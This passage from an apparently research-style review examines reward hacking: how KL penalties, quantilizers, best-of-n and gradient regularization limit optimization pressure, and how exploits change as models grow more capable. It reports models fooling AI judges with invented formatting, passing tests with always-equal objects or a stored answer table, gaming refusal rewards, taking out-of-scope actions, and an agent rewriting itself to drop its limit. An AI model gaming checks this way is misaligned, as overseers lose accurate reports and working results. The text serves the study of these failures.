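Ackermann and colleagues attribute the improvement to the shape of the proxy score around the trained model. Small changes to the model's weights make the score drop steeply at a sharp peak but hardly affect it at a flat one. After each reset, the gradient (the rate at which the score changes with the weights) grew suddenly, then shrank once the score had levelled off. As it shrank, the peak became flatter and the reward model scored the current outputs more accurately. The next round could then start from a region where the proxy was more reliable.

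For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they also tried weakening the penalty without resets, but no fixed penalty weight β they tested worked as well as the resets. Lowering β in stages while keeping the original reference model worked better, but still not as well as the resets. They suggest that resets keep the model near the good region it found in the previous round, which a weaker pull towards the original model does not do. Longer rounds gave better results but required more computation.

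Resets made little difference to DPO. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

### Penalizing sharp peaks directly

The argument for flat peaks assumes that nearly identical answers have nearly equal true value. If a reward model gives two such answers very different scores, it must be wrong about at least one of them. Suppose the true rewards of similar answers differ by at most ℓ, while the proxy scores differ by more than K in a fraction P of the pairs that the model writes. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, if K is greater than ℓ, the reward model's average prediction error exceeds that of the true reward by at least

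2(σ(K) − σ(ℓ))²P,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts a difference in scores into a probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. With K = 2 and ℓ = 0.2, the minimum excess is 0.22P. A policy at a sharp peak can produce many such pairs, whereas one on a broad plateau produces few.

The proof linking flat peaks to fewer such pairs assumes that outputs vary continuously. Language models generate discrete tokens, so the evidence that the link holds for them is mainly experimental.

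Gradient regularization applies the idea directly by subtracting γ times the squared length of the gradient from the average proxy score. The program calculates the gradient, shifts the weights slightly in that direction, recalculates the gradient using the same answers, and uses the difference to steer towards flatter regions. The method does not limit how far the model moves from the reference policy. It adds little time. In one mathematics experiment, the policy update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

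Ackermann and colleagues tested the method without a KL penalty. The instruction task measures how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. The other rows show accuracy on school mathematics after training with either an AI judge or a fixed rule for checking answers:

| Task and model size | No regularization | KL penalty | KL with resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
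| Instructions, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics with AI judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | – | 41.0% |
| Mathematics with AI judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |
| Mathematics with fixed rule, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | – | 56.2% |
| Mathematics with fixed rule, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | – | 75.7% |

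The clearest exploits appeared in training with the AI judge. The judge could see the correct answer, but a model trained without regularization still learned to fool it with excess brackets and invented formatting tags. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of the problems before training, but only 1.9% after training without regularization.

With the fixed rule, the unregularized 0.5-billion-parameter model over-optimized for formatting points. Gradient regularization gave slightly worse formatting but more correct answers. On a harder mathematics benchmark, accuracy was 57.6% with gradient regularization and 54.8% without it. In the unregularized run, accuracy on the hardest questions also fell somewhat after step 250. Ackermann and colleagues regard this drop as reward hacking too, though it looks more like uneven learning than an exploit.

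The comparison with KL penalties is less certain than it appears in the table. In the mathematics tests, Ackermann and colleagues tuned neither β nor γ, so a better-chosen KL penalty might have narrowed the gap. In the instruction task, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the training preferences and the final judgements, so problems it overlooks could have gone undetected. When they repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction experiment with other reward models, resets did slightly better than gradient regularization with the most accurate one (42.4% against 40.2%), so gradient regularization seems most useful when the reward model is poor.

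In the runs with an AI judge, the gradient grew as the model began to exploit the judge, which suggests that developers could use a growing gradient as a warning sign. But Moya and colleagues' proof covers training records that include every gradient, so this sign cannot be reliable on every task. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy might have flat peaks in the wrong places. Gradient regularization could then encourage exploits, and a small gradient would be falsely reassuring.

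An exploit that works regardless of how the model phrases its answer could produce a flat peak. This may be why gradient regularization failed in Deng and colleagues' test, where the loophole was in the prompt. It could fail for the coding agent too, because a program that returns stored test answers passes the tests no matter what its variables are called.

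## What greater capability changes when optimization pressure is fixed

The coding agent's abilities have stayed the same in every calculation so far. Suppose its developers switch to a more capable model without changing q, n, β or the threshold. The new model may predict more accurately which behaviour will score well. It may produce exploits more often, its actions may have larger effects, and it may solve more tasks honestly. These changes usually occur together, but they affect the limits in very different ways.

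### Better predictions of what will score well

A quantilizer must rank behaviours before sampling from the best of them, and a weak agent may rank them badly. Suppose the agent can tell which programs will pass the tests but doesn't foresee that the exploit scores 1.5. It treats the exploit like any other passing program, and with q = 1% it uses the exploit 0.05% of the time. An agent that predicts the scores correctly puts the exploit at the top of its ranking and uses it 1% of the time.

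Better prediction cannot raise that figure. The proof that Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q uses only the fact that the surviving behaviours' reference probabilities add up to q. The bound therefore holds for any ranking, even one an adversary designed to put exploits first. Best-of-100 has the same protection, which a maximizer lacks.

A KL budget limits how far a policy can move, but a better training process can get more reward within the same budget. Cohen and colleagues trained four teaching agents with the same budget of 10 nats and discarded one as insufficiently optimized because it earned much less reward than the others.

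The limit on optimization pressure that contains a better judge also limits how useful that judge can be. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen (2023) suggests that a quantilizer with q = 0.1% and human behaviour as its reference is about as intelligent as one human in a thousand, though he warns that the comparison is very rough. Developers who want more than that need a more capable reference policy.

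### A reference policy that produces more exploits

Suppose the new reference policy uses the exploit in one attempt out of 100 instead of one in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 1% still multiplies that probability by at most 100, but this now allows it to use the exploit every time. The bound on hidden cost doesn't rule this out either, because the reference policy's expected hidden cost is now 0.015 and 100 times that is 1.5, the hidden cost of using the exploit every time. A quantilizer restrains a behaviour only if the reference policy's probability of that behaviour is below q.

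A cheating rate near 1% is plausible, since METR found a rate of 0.7% for o3. If developers used a model with a 0.7% rate as the reference for another round of selection, and its exploits outscored everything else, a quantilizer with q = 1% would cheat 70% of the time.

A maximizer uses a new exploit as soon as it recognizes that the exploit is its best option. For a quantilizer, the exploit also has to become reasonably probable under the reference policy. Arbital recommends that an AI choose among strategies its designers have approved, rather than among all conceivable strategies except banned ones. A fixed reference policy is a soft version of such an approved list, but it loses this protection against new exploits if developers replace it with each new model.

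A better imitation of the same humans isn't necessarily a safer reference. Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show exactly the failure their theorem predicts for an ideal imitator, but they expect the concern to grow as systems become more careful and open-minded. They advise against approximating ideal Bayesian imitation.

A very accurate predictor can also leave a quantilizer too little to select from. If the predictor assigns 99.9% probability to a person writing a particular program, a quantilizer with q = 1% writes that program at least 90% of the time, even if the program is mediocre. One suggested remedy is to vary the imagined circumstances, for example by predicting what the person would do after thinking of a random word or seeing the options in a different order.

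### Ordinary actions with larger effects

An action's hidden harm can change even if its frequency doesn't. Suppose the programmers in the demonstrations run a search script in one attempt out of 1,000. While such scripts are simple, each run does 0.01 points of hidden harm, so for a quantilizer with q = 1%, the script's average harm is at most 0.001 points per attempt. Later, the same command starts a script that calls a powerful AI model, and the harm per run rises to 100 points. The limit on the average harm is now 10 points, although q and every amplification factor are unchanged. Developers who still relied on the original estimate of harm would underestimate this limit by a factor of 10,000.

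MIRI gives the example of an AI that could reduce cancer rates by making people die of some other disease. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the action has very low probability under the reference policy. But a quantilizer's protection is limited to such unusual actions, and doesn't cover an ordinary command that has new consequences.

Describing behaviour in more detail helps somewhat. If the reference policy covers complete scripts, a powerful script that no human would write has a very low probability. If it covers only kinds of action, such as "run a search script", the powerful script shares the probability of all the harmless ones. More detail doesn't help, however, when the script is the same but the program it calls has improved.

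The other limits have the same problem, since a KL penalty depends on how improbable an action is, regardless of its effects. Arbital's example is a thermostat, which forces part of the environment towards a particular temperature. If small devices like this don't count as extra optimization, an agent can add a lot of optimization without building another agent.

MIRI mentions a variant called targeted-impact quantilization, in which designers specify a domain where the quantilizer should have little impact, rather than requiring low impact everywhere. For a coding agent, this domain might be everything outside its workspace. Someone would still have to work out which commands affect anything outside the workspace.

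### The example with a more capable agent

Greater capability also makes honest work succeed more often. The table shows how often each method uses the exploit at its original setting. For early stopping, it shows when the exploit overtakes honest work.

| Method and setting | Original agent | Exploit at 1 in 100 | Exploit at 1 in 100, honest success at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
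| Best-of-100 | 1.0% | 63% | 63% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.25 | 0.34% | 26% | 8.4% |
| Sampling until a pass | 0.05% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| Early stopping, overtaking time | 15.2 | 6.0 | 8.8 |

More honest solutions don't make the quantilizer or best-of-100 use the exploit less often, because they rank below it. The quantilizer fills its top 1% with exploits first, and best-of-100 picks an exploit whenever it draws one. If the scorer capped results at 1 and the agent broke ties at random, both methods would use the exploit 4.8% of the time with honest success at 20%, and 1.2% with honest success at 80%.

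For the other methods, the result depends on how common the exploit is relative to honest work. Sampling until an output passes keeps the reference policy's ratio of exploits to honest successes, which is 1 to 20, or 1 to 80 after honest work improves. A KL penalty multiplies that ratio by a fixed factor. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) calls this reweighting an exponential tilt. With β = 0.25, the factor is always 7.4, so a fourfold rise in honest success makes exploits much rarer.

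With early stopping, an exploit that starts out more frequent overtakes honest work sooner, because its relative advantage grows throughout training. Stopping at t = 6.5, the best time for the original agent, now gives 56% exploits, or 24% if honest success has also risen to 80%.

Measuring the KL divergence would not reveal the problem. At β = 0.25, the original agent ends up 1.27 nats from its reference policy. The agent with 80% honest success ends up only 0.28 nats from its own, because its reference already solves most tasks. By this measure it is under much less optimization pressure, but it uses the exploit about 25 times as often. A fixed KL budget doesn't protect against this either. A budget of 3.6 nats previously allowed a policy to use the exploit up to 47% of the time, but it allows up to 87% once the reference policy uses the exploit one time in 100.

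The rate of honest solutions cannot exceed 100%, so from 20% it can grow at most fivefold, which cannot offset a hundredfold increase in exploits. On a hard task, the rate starts lower and can grow by a larger factor. Suppose honest solutions rise from 0.1% of attempts to 20%, while the exploit again rises from 0.01% to 1%. For an agent that samples until something passes, the share of exploits among its final answers falls from 9% to 4.8%. For the quantilizer with q = 1%, that share still rises from 1% to 100%.

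### Keeping a weaker reference policy

Developers can freeze the reference policy so that exploits don't become more common under it. They keep an older model, or a record of human work, and measure every later agent against that. In theory, the optimum under a KL penalty depends only on the reference policy and the scores, so making the trained model more capable doesn't change it. If the agent uses quantilization or best-of-n sampling, all its attempts come from the old model, and the new model only helps rank them.

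Freezing sacrifices the most performance on tasks that the old model can hardly do. Suppose the weak reference solves a hard task honestly in 0.1% of attempts and uses the exploit in 0.01%, while a more capable one manages 80% and 1%:

| Method and setting | Weak reference: honest | Weak reference: exploit | Able reference: honest | Able reference: exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.1% | 0.01% | 80% | 1% |
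| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 10% | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| Best-of-100 | 9.4% | 1.0% | 37% | 63% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.25 | 5.0% | 3.7% | 91% | 8.4% |
| Sampling until a pass | 91% | 9% | 99% | 1.2% |

With the weak reference, the quantilizer and best-of-100 rarely cheat, but they fail about 90% of the time. Weakening the KL penalty wouldn't solve this, because no value of β raises the share of honest solutions above about 20%, and at the β that achieves this share, the agent cheats more than half the time. Sampling until an attempt passes does better, but it needs an average of 909 attempts instead of 1.2.

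So a capable reference policy is often the better choice if developers also select much less strongly. Imitating it gives 80% honest solutions and 1% exploits. A quantilizer with q = 81%, which discards only the failures, gives 98.8% honest solutions and 1.2% exploits. But if a single exploit could do enormous damage, even 1% is too many, and a weak reference that mostly fails may be better.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) finds another drawback of anchoring to a fixed base model. Getting within ε of the highest possible reward requires the penalty weight to shrink at least in proportion to ε. With a penalty that weak, the probability of the best answers can fall exponentially during training before the penalty pulls back strongly. This happens even with exact gradients and a separate parameter for each behaviour, so neither sampling noise nor interference between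 behaviours is the cause.

Arbital raises the related concern that a quantilizer would probably aim for something less than good long-run outcomes if those outcomes are very improbable given the status quo. Curing a disease that nobody has ever cured might be that improbable.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to human behaviour could limit a superhuman system, and they claim only to offer a path to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". Their cautious imitator would also sometimes need human help, though they cite an encouraging result that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. The probability can therefore exceed any given level only a finite number of times. But even a cautious frozen reference does not address ordinary actions whose effects have grown.

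### Setting q from the error in the proxy

Instead of choosing q by hand, Gillen proposes deriving it from how accurate the proxy is. His agent has a probability distribution over what the true objective might be, which it could learn from demonstrations that people have rated. Let ℓ be the negative logarithm of the density that this distribution assigns to a behaviour's true value, so that ℓ is small when the prediction is good. Developers test the distribution on ratings they kept out of training, which gives an upper limit B on the average of ℓ over ordinary behaviour. By the same step as in Taylor's bound, a policy with a maximum amplification of 1/q satisfies

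average of (ℓ + C) ≤ (B + C)/q,

where C is a constant large enough to keep ℓ + C from being negative. The agent considers every true objective that meets this condition and chooses the policy that does best under the worst of them. As the proxy improves, B falls and the agent can select harder. Gillen argues that the damage from Goodhart's law should therefore stay roughly constant as the proxy improves and the optimization becomes stronger.

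Let k be the reference policy's expected hidden loss, and choose q so that the worst-case loss, k/q, stays at 0.015. In the original example, k is 0.00015, so q is 1%. If better tests make the exploit ten times rarer, k falls to 0.000015 and q to 0.1%. The agent then selects ten times harder but still uses the exploit 1% of the time. If the reference policy instead uses the exploit in one attempt in 100, k is 0.015 and q is 100%, so the agent only imitates the reference policy.

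Gillen's agent maximizes the value it can guarantee instead of holding the loss constant. If the error measure is k, the best policy is always a quantilizer. In the three versions of the coding example, the best q is 20.01%, 21% and 81%, and the agent uses the exploit 0.05%, 4.8% and 1.2% of the time. With Gillen's own error measure, the best policy sometimes also leaves out the very top of the ranking, where the estimates are too noisy, and this could remove the exploit altogether.

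The calculation works only if developers measure the error again whenever capability changes. Suppose they keep using k = 0.00015 after the exploit's frequency rises to one in 100. The formula then gives q = 1% and a supposed minimum true score of 1.485, but the agent uses the exploit every time and the true score is zero. Testing on held-back ratings is valid only if future behaviour comes from the same distribution as the test data, and a new reference policy changes that distribution.

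Exploits are easier to find by sampling when they are more frequent. If one attempt in 100 contains an exploit, a sample of 1,000 attempts would contain about ten. But reviewers still have to recognize them, and a more capable model may write exploits that are harder to spot.

Developers could instead use a theoretical upper limit on the error, but these limits can be far above the actual error. Gillen cites a limit of about 16% for a handwritten-digit classifier whose actual error is about 1.8%. In his own toy examples, he assumed a limit more than ten times the real error. Overestimating the error this way is safe but makes the agent more cautious than necessary.

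### Objections to Gillen's proposal

One commenter replied that the method limits the damage from Goodhart's law without eliminating it. Gillen agreed that it would still slightly favour policies whose value the proxy overestimates. The commenter also expected people to be constantly tempted to allow slightly more optimization, because each increase would do little harm until one crossed a threshold. Gillen thought deriving q from theory might make people less inclined to adjust it, but acknowledged that his version limits capabilities in a way people will want to bypass.

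Another commenter pointed out that almost every way of restraining an agent, including a KL penalty, is optimal for some worst-case problem. Proving that a method is optimal therefore isn't enough, because its worst case must also resemble the errors designers actually face. Gillen agreed, and considered his main contribution to be the argument that avoiding overestimates in the proxy is the right problem to solve.

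The same commenter noted that a model's limited capacity implicitly restrains it. Gillen didn't want to rely on this without understanding it better. Limited capacity is also the only restraint that greater capability directly removes, since a model too weak to represent an exploit can't use it, however strong the optimization pressure.

*AISC team report: Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023), from a follow-up project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, asks whether an agent needs such a limit at all. It argues that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true objective should simply maximize expected value. In one example, the proxy is much less accurate for some actions than for others. A very high proxy score is then mostly a sign of a large error, so the actions with the highest expected true value have moderate scores. Similarly, a calibrated coding agent could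 infer from a score of 1.5 that a program is probably cheating.

Nobody knows how to specify the right beliefs in advance, and computing them exactly is infeasible. An agent that maximizes expected value under approximate beliefs is again optimizing a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies again one level up, to the beliefs. The researchers expected Bayesian reasoning to reduce the problem at the first level but doubted that adding further levels would help. A more capable agent might have better beliefs, but it would also search harder for the places where they are wrong.

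### Whether a more capable agent keeps its limit

An agent that can rewrite itself might remove the limit on its optimization pressure. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, by Alex Appel, begins with the standard argument for this. For an agent with an ordinary utility function, choosing randomly among several options is optimal only if all of them are optimal. An agent that sometimes picks a worse option therefore has an incentive to rewrite itself to stop doing so, and it gets better at acting on that incentive as it becomes more capable.

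Appel's solution is to replace the agent's single utility function with a set of them. The agent judges each policy by the function in the set that gives that policy the lowest average value. For a quantilizer, the set contains every function whose average difference from the proxy is small under the reference policy. A maximizer puts all its probability on one behaviour, and some function in the set gives that behaviour a very low value. A random choice among the top fraction of behaviours does better by this standard, so even a very capable agent has no reason to turn itself into a maximizer.

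Other ways of measuring the size of the errors give different agents. Averaging the errors gives a quantilizer. Taking the square root of the average squared error gives an agent that selects behaviours in proportion to their reference probability times how far their score exceeds a threshold, so it favours the highest scores more than a quantilizer does. Limiting only the largest error gives a maximizer restricted to behaviours that the reference policy sometimes produces.

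Appel proves that such an agent does at least as well, by its original standard, if it keeps its set of functions and updates them in a particular way as events unfold. The update is awkward because it depends on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose. If one possible objective is already well satisfied in those situations, the agent can largely ignore it in the present one.

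The construction also assumes that the agent believes it cannot correct the errors in its proxy. A capable agent that believed it could discover the true objective might narrow the set until almost nothing restrained it. It would then depend on its own conclusions being accurate, as the AI Safety Camp researchers' approximate maximizer does.

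## Measurements of exploits as models get stronger

The calculations so far show how a more capable agent could use more exploits under an unchanged limit, but not how often this happens. Two early experiments gave different answers. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained reinforcement learning agents on faulty proxy rewards. They varied the size of the agent's network, how finely it could control its actions, how noisy its observations were, and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. Sometimes, past a certain level of capability, agents abruptly switched to a different kind of behaviour that sharply reduced their true reward.

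These experiments don't separate capability from optimization pressure. Training time is a form of pressure, and the experiments didn't keep the agents equally close to a reference policy when varying the other three variables. The abrupt switches might mean that the more capable agents had discovered something new, but rising pressure can also cause an abrupt switch. In idealized training, the coding agent's exploit rate climbs from 17% to 80% between t = 12 and t = 18, even though the agent knows about the exploit from the start.

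*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* comes much closer to isolating the effect of capability. It compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimizing both against the same 12-million-parameter proxy with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. But both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence from their starting points, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same at equal KL divergence. A second comparison, with a 3-billion-parameter proxy, gave similar results.

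The researchers had thought the larger model might overoptimize much sooner. It didn't, and its KL divergence was lower after the same number of reinforcement learning steps. They suggest that a larger model may differ only in imitating the human demonstrations more accurately. Best-of-n sampling can multiply the frequency of a bad answer by at most n, whatever the model's size. Similar gaps at the same n therefore suggest that both models produced overrated answers about equally often.

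This is good evidence that greater capability doesn't necessarily weaken a fixed limit, but it covers only two model sizes, and the models wrote only single answers. A threshold like those Pan and colleagues found could lie above 6 billion parameters, especially since the models tested here were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

Models at similar KL divergences can overoptimize by different amounts. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes Pythia models trained with a reward for varied output instead of a penalty on KL divergence. The 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models moved steadily away from the reference policy without immediately collapsing, while the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at similar divergences. Size alone can't explain this difference, since the middle size did worst. The results also depended heavily on the learning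 rate, so the cause may be unstable training rather than capability.

### Exploits that take skill to find

Larger models cheated much more in an experiment where cheating required some knowledge of software testing. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on about 3,200 programming problems and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests. The tests had three deliberate weaknesses, one of which let a program pass by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the incomplete tests but less than 10% of the full ones.

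They also measured whether each model understood the exploits. They showed it a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each program solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. The understanding score is the share of hacks for which the model clearly addressed all three questions, as judged by two other language models.

| Qwen2.5 model | Hack rate after training | Understanding score |
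|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 8% | 0.10 |
| 7 billion parameters | 48% | 0.62 |
| 14 billion parameters | 65% | 0.78 |

Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families had hack rates between 45% and 50%, so the result isn't limited to Qwen.

Three model sizes are too few to establish the threshold-like pattern that Beigi and colleagues describe. A steady increase with each doubling in size fits just as well, since the hack rate rises by about 18 percentage points per doubling between the first two models and by 17 points between the last two. The comparison may also mix base and instruction-tuned models. The 7-billion-parameter model's understanding score is the same as the base version's, while the 14-billion-parameter model's results resemble those of the main experiment, which used an instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning raised the understanding score in all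 three model families, so it may account for part of the last increase.

All the models had the same tests, reward and training budget, but Beigi and colleagues don't report their KL divergences, so the optimization pressure may have differed between models. In idealized training, the coding agent uses its exploit 0.34% of the time at t = 4 and 6.9% of the time at t = 10. A model that learned two and a half times as fast as another would therefore cheat 20 times as often after the same number of steps, even if both knew the same exploits.

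The 14-billion-parameter model's ability to explain how a hack worked passed a set threshold at about step 103, well before frequent cheating began at about step 164. Among checkpoints that cheated less than 5% of the time, those that scored low on this ability had a hack rate of 5% twenty steps later, while those that scored high had a rate of 37%. A low hack rate therefore doesn't rule out frequent cheating soon afterward.

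In another experiment, Beigi and colleagues changed what the model had learned while keeping its size the same. At step 180, they replaced the faulty tests with the full ones. The hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the understanding score hardly changed. After 80 steps they brought back the faulty tests, and the hack rate reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

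Prior learning had greatly reduced the training needed to produce frequent cheating. Some of the reduction came from a head start, since the model was still cheating 3% of the time. In idealized training, an exploit that starts at 3% reaches 25% in less than a third of the time taken by one that starts at 0.01%, if both have the same advantage over other behaviour. Whatever the cause, developers who repair a reward shouldn't assume that the old stopping point is still safe if another loophole appears.

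### Tasks on which stronger models do better

Stronger models did better on *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a set of 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agent can see tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests check whether the features work together, as the written specification requires. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking by the difference between the two pass rates.

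Zhao and colleagues kept the tasks and tests the same and varied the model, the software that runs it as an agent, and the method of searching for better programs. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Models with higher MMLU scores had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one.

Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap is close to 100% minus the hidden-test score. The trend mostly means that stronger models write programs that work better. In one database task, an agent passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because it had written separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't share information. The program technically counts as an exploit because it scores highly and fails the true objective, but the agent may have been unable to write a better one.

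Deliberate exploits were rare. In one extreme case, OpenAI's Codex agent had to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. It used an existing compiler to get the correct output for each visible test and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

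The average gap could shrink even if this kind of cheating became more common. Suppose two models both pass all the visible tests. The weaker one passes 60% of the hidden tests and cheats deliberately in 1% of runs, while the stronger one passes 80% and cheats deliberately in 5%. The gap falls from 40 points to 20, even though deliberate cheating is five times as common.

Longer searches increase the pressure on a given model. They didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew as the search continued. The number of search steps doesn't limit pressure the way n does in best-of-n sampling, because each step can build on an earlier program. A 20-step search can make an exploit more than 20 times as likely as in a single attempt.

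The gap also depends on how hard the task is for the model. The gap's 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only part of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. If developers give stronger models longer tasks, the gap may not shrink in practice.

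Larger models also exploited their rewards less in Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images and to refuse dangerous requests. A larger model then judged which responses were reward hacking, such as needless refusals and generic answers. The table gives the percentage of such responses on questions that were clearly safe or clearly dangerous:

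| What the reward checks | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model answered or refused | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| The above, plus words shared with a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| All of the above, plus keywords for objects in the image | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

The first reward's values help to explain why size mattered. Refusing a dangerous request earns 3 points and answering it costs 3. Answering a harmless request earns 1.5 and refusing it costs 1.5. If the model thinks a request is dangerous with probability p, refusing earns more on average when

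3p − 1.5(1 − p) > −3p + 1.5(1 − p),

which simplifies to p > 1/3. A model that can't tell the two kinds of request apart will therefore refuse many harmless ones. A better model is more often sure that a request is harmless, so it gains less from refusing.

The reward has other faults that better recognition doesn't remove. It subtracts 0.01 points per word and adds 0.1 if a response is longer than five words, but it ignores whether the answer is right. A six-word reply to a harmless question can score 1.54 points, while a careful 100-word answer scores 0.60. This may partly explain why 55% of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses were worse after training with this reward, compared with 26% for the second reward, which gives points for words from a reference answer.

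The third row shows that additional checks can make a proxy worse. Hack rates in that row were higher than with the second reward at every size, and a response can pass the keyword check by naming objects without using the image to answer the question. On a separate set of questions about charts, Yao and colleagues added a language model to check whether answers were based on the image, which lowered the hack rate from 10.0% to 8.5%.

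Yao and colleagues kept the KL penalty weight at 0.04 for every model size but don't report the KL divergences. As the coding example showed, a fixed weight can leave a stronger model much closer to its reference policy. The smallest model's initial supervised training also used compressed 4-bit weights, unlike the larger models'. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about the effect of size under one training recipe, but doesn't separate the effect of capability from that of optimization pressure.

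A stress test on three of the sizes made the exploit much easier. The reward gave 5 points for one exact sentence of refusal, whatever the question. The table shows the hack rates for three reinforcement learning algorithms:

| Algorithm | Hack rate from 2B to 8B |
|---|---|
| GRPO | Between 48% and 53% at every size |
| RLOO | 67% to 68% at every size |
| DAPO | Fell from 67.2% to 45.5% |

With RLOO, larger models also lost more answer quality. Since the models were trained on the same reward, a trend with model size can depend on the training algorithm as well as the task.

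### How the trends can point in opposite directions

Capability helps an agent both to find exploits and to do honest work. Which effect is larger depends on what each of them requires:

| Experiment | What the exploit requires | How greater capability could help | Change with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues | Knowing how to fool the tests | Finding the exploit | More hacks |
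| Zhao and colleagues | Usually, features that work only separately | Combining the features | Smaller gap |
| Yao and colleagues, first reward | Refusing when unsure, or giving a poor answer | Recognizing harmless requests | Fewer hacks |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* | Writing answers that the proxy overrates | Imitating human answers more accurately | Almost no change |

The trend could reverse on a single task. Suppose an agent samples until something passes, and its reference policy improves twice. The first version solves the task honestly in 5% of attempts and uses an exploit in 0.01%. The second version knows more about the tests, and the figures become 20% and 1%. The third is also better at programming, and they become 80% and 1%. The share of exploits among accepted programs rises from 0.2% to 4.8%, then falls to 1.2%. Researchers would conclude that capability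 increases cheating if they compared the first two versions, and that it reduces cheating if they compared the last two.

The reward affects the trend by determining whether a model gains from honest skill. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, a program that exploits gaps in the tests to pass them all gets the same reward as a correct one, so becoming a better programmer doesn't make honest work earn more than the exploit. Yao and colleagues' second reward is higher for answers that resemble a good reference, so a larger model can use its extra ability to earn more reward honestly. This could explain why hacking fell most when the better reward was combined with a larger model.

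Better proxies help only if the agent can satisfy them. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task, the gap rose by 25 points as the agent struggled to meet conflicting demands on closely connected code.

Measures of capability also differ. Comparing sizes within one model family keeps much of the training similar, whereas comparing MMLU scores involves finished models from different companies, which may have trained them differently to avoid cheating. More careful training could therefore produce both a high MMLU score and a small gap. MMLU also doesn't measure programming skill or knowledge of how to fool tests.

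The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* hypothesizes that reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter. It predicts that exploits will progress from superficial habits, such as long or flattering answers, to made-up reasoning, manipulation of the judge and finally tampering with the tests. Reward hacking could get worse in this way even if the total number of exploits fell, because the remaining ones might be more serious. One of the causes the survey proposes is "search pressure exerted by powerful policies", which combines optimization pressure with model capability. An experiment would need to separate these two factors.

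### Evaluations of frontier models

Tests of the newest models show that the problem persists in highly capable systems, but they are even less useful for isolating its cause. METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending only on how cheating runs were scored. The model and its training were the same across these estimates, so neither capability nor optimization pressure changed.

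The range does show a problem for any study that plots cheating against capability. If cheating counts as success, models that cheat more look more capable, which can make the two seem positively related even when they aren't. Counting cheating as failure creates the opposite bias, because a model gets no credit for tasks it cheated on but could have solved honestly. Researchers can avoid both biases by measuring capability on separate tasks without known loopholes.

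In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took out-of-scope actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated cyber tests. The models differ in training as well as capability, and the comparison doesn't hold their distance from a common reference policy fixed. The newer model might be able to act outside its permitted scope in more ways, or its training might have favoured such behaviour more strongly.

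### An experiment that would separate capability from pressure

No published experiment on tool-using agents appears to vary capability while holding KL divergence, q or n fixed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* does this for single answers. Extending this comparison to agents would require several model sizes from one family, preferably at least five, since a threshold could fall between two widely spaced sizes.

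The models could work on short programming tasks with visible tests that contain known weaknesses and hidden tests that are much more thorough. Some exploits should be easy and others should take skill. Each model would also attempt the same tasks with the weaknesses removed, to distinguish cheating from inability. Every task should have an honest solution that at least some of the models can find, because impossible tasks would make all of them look prone to cheating.

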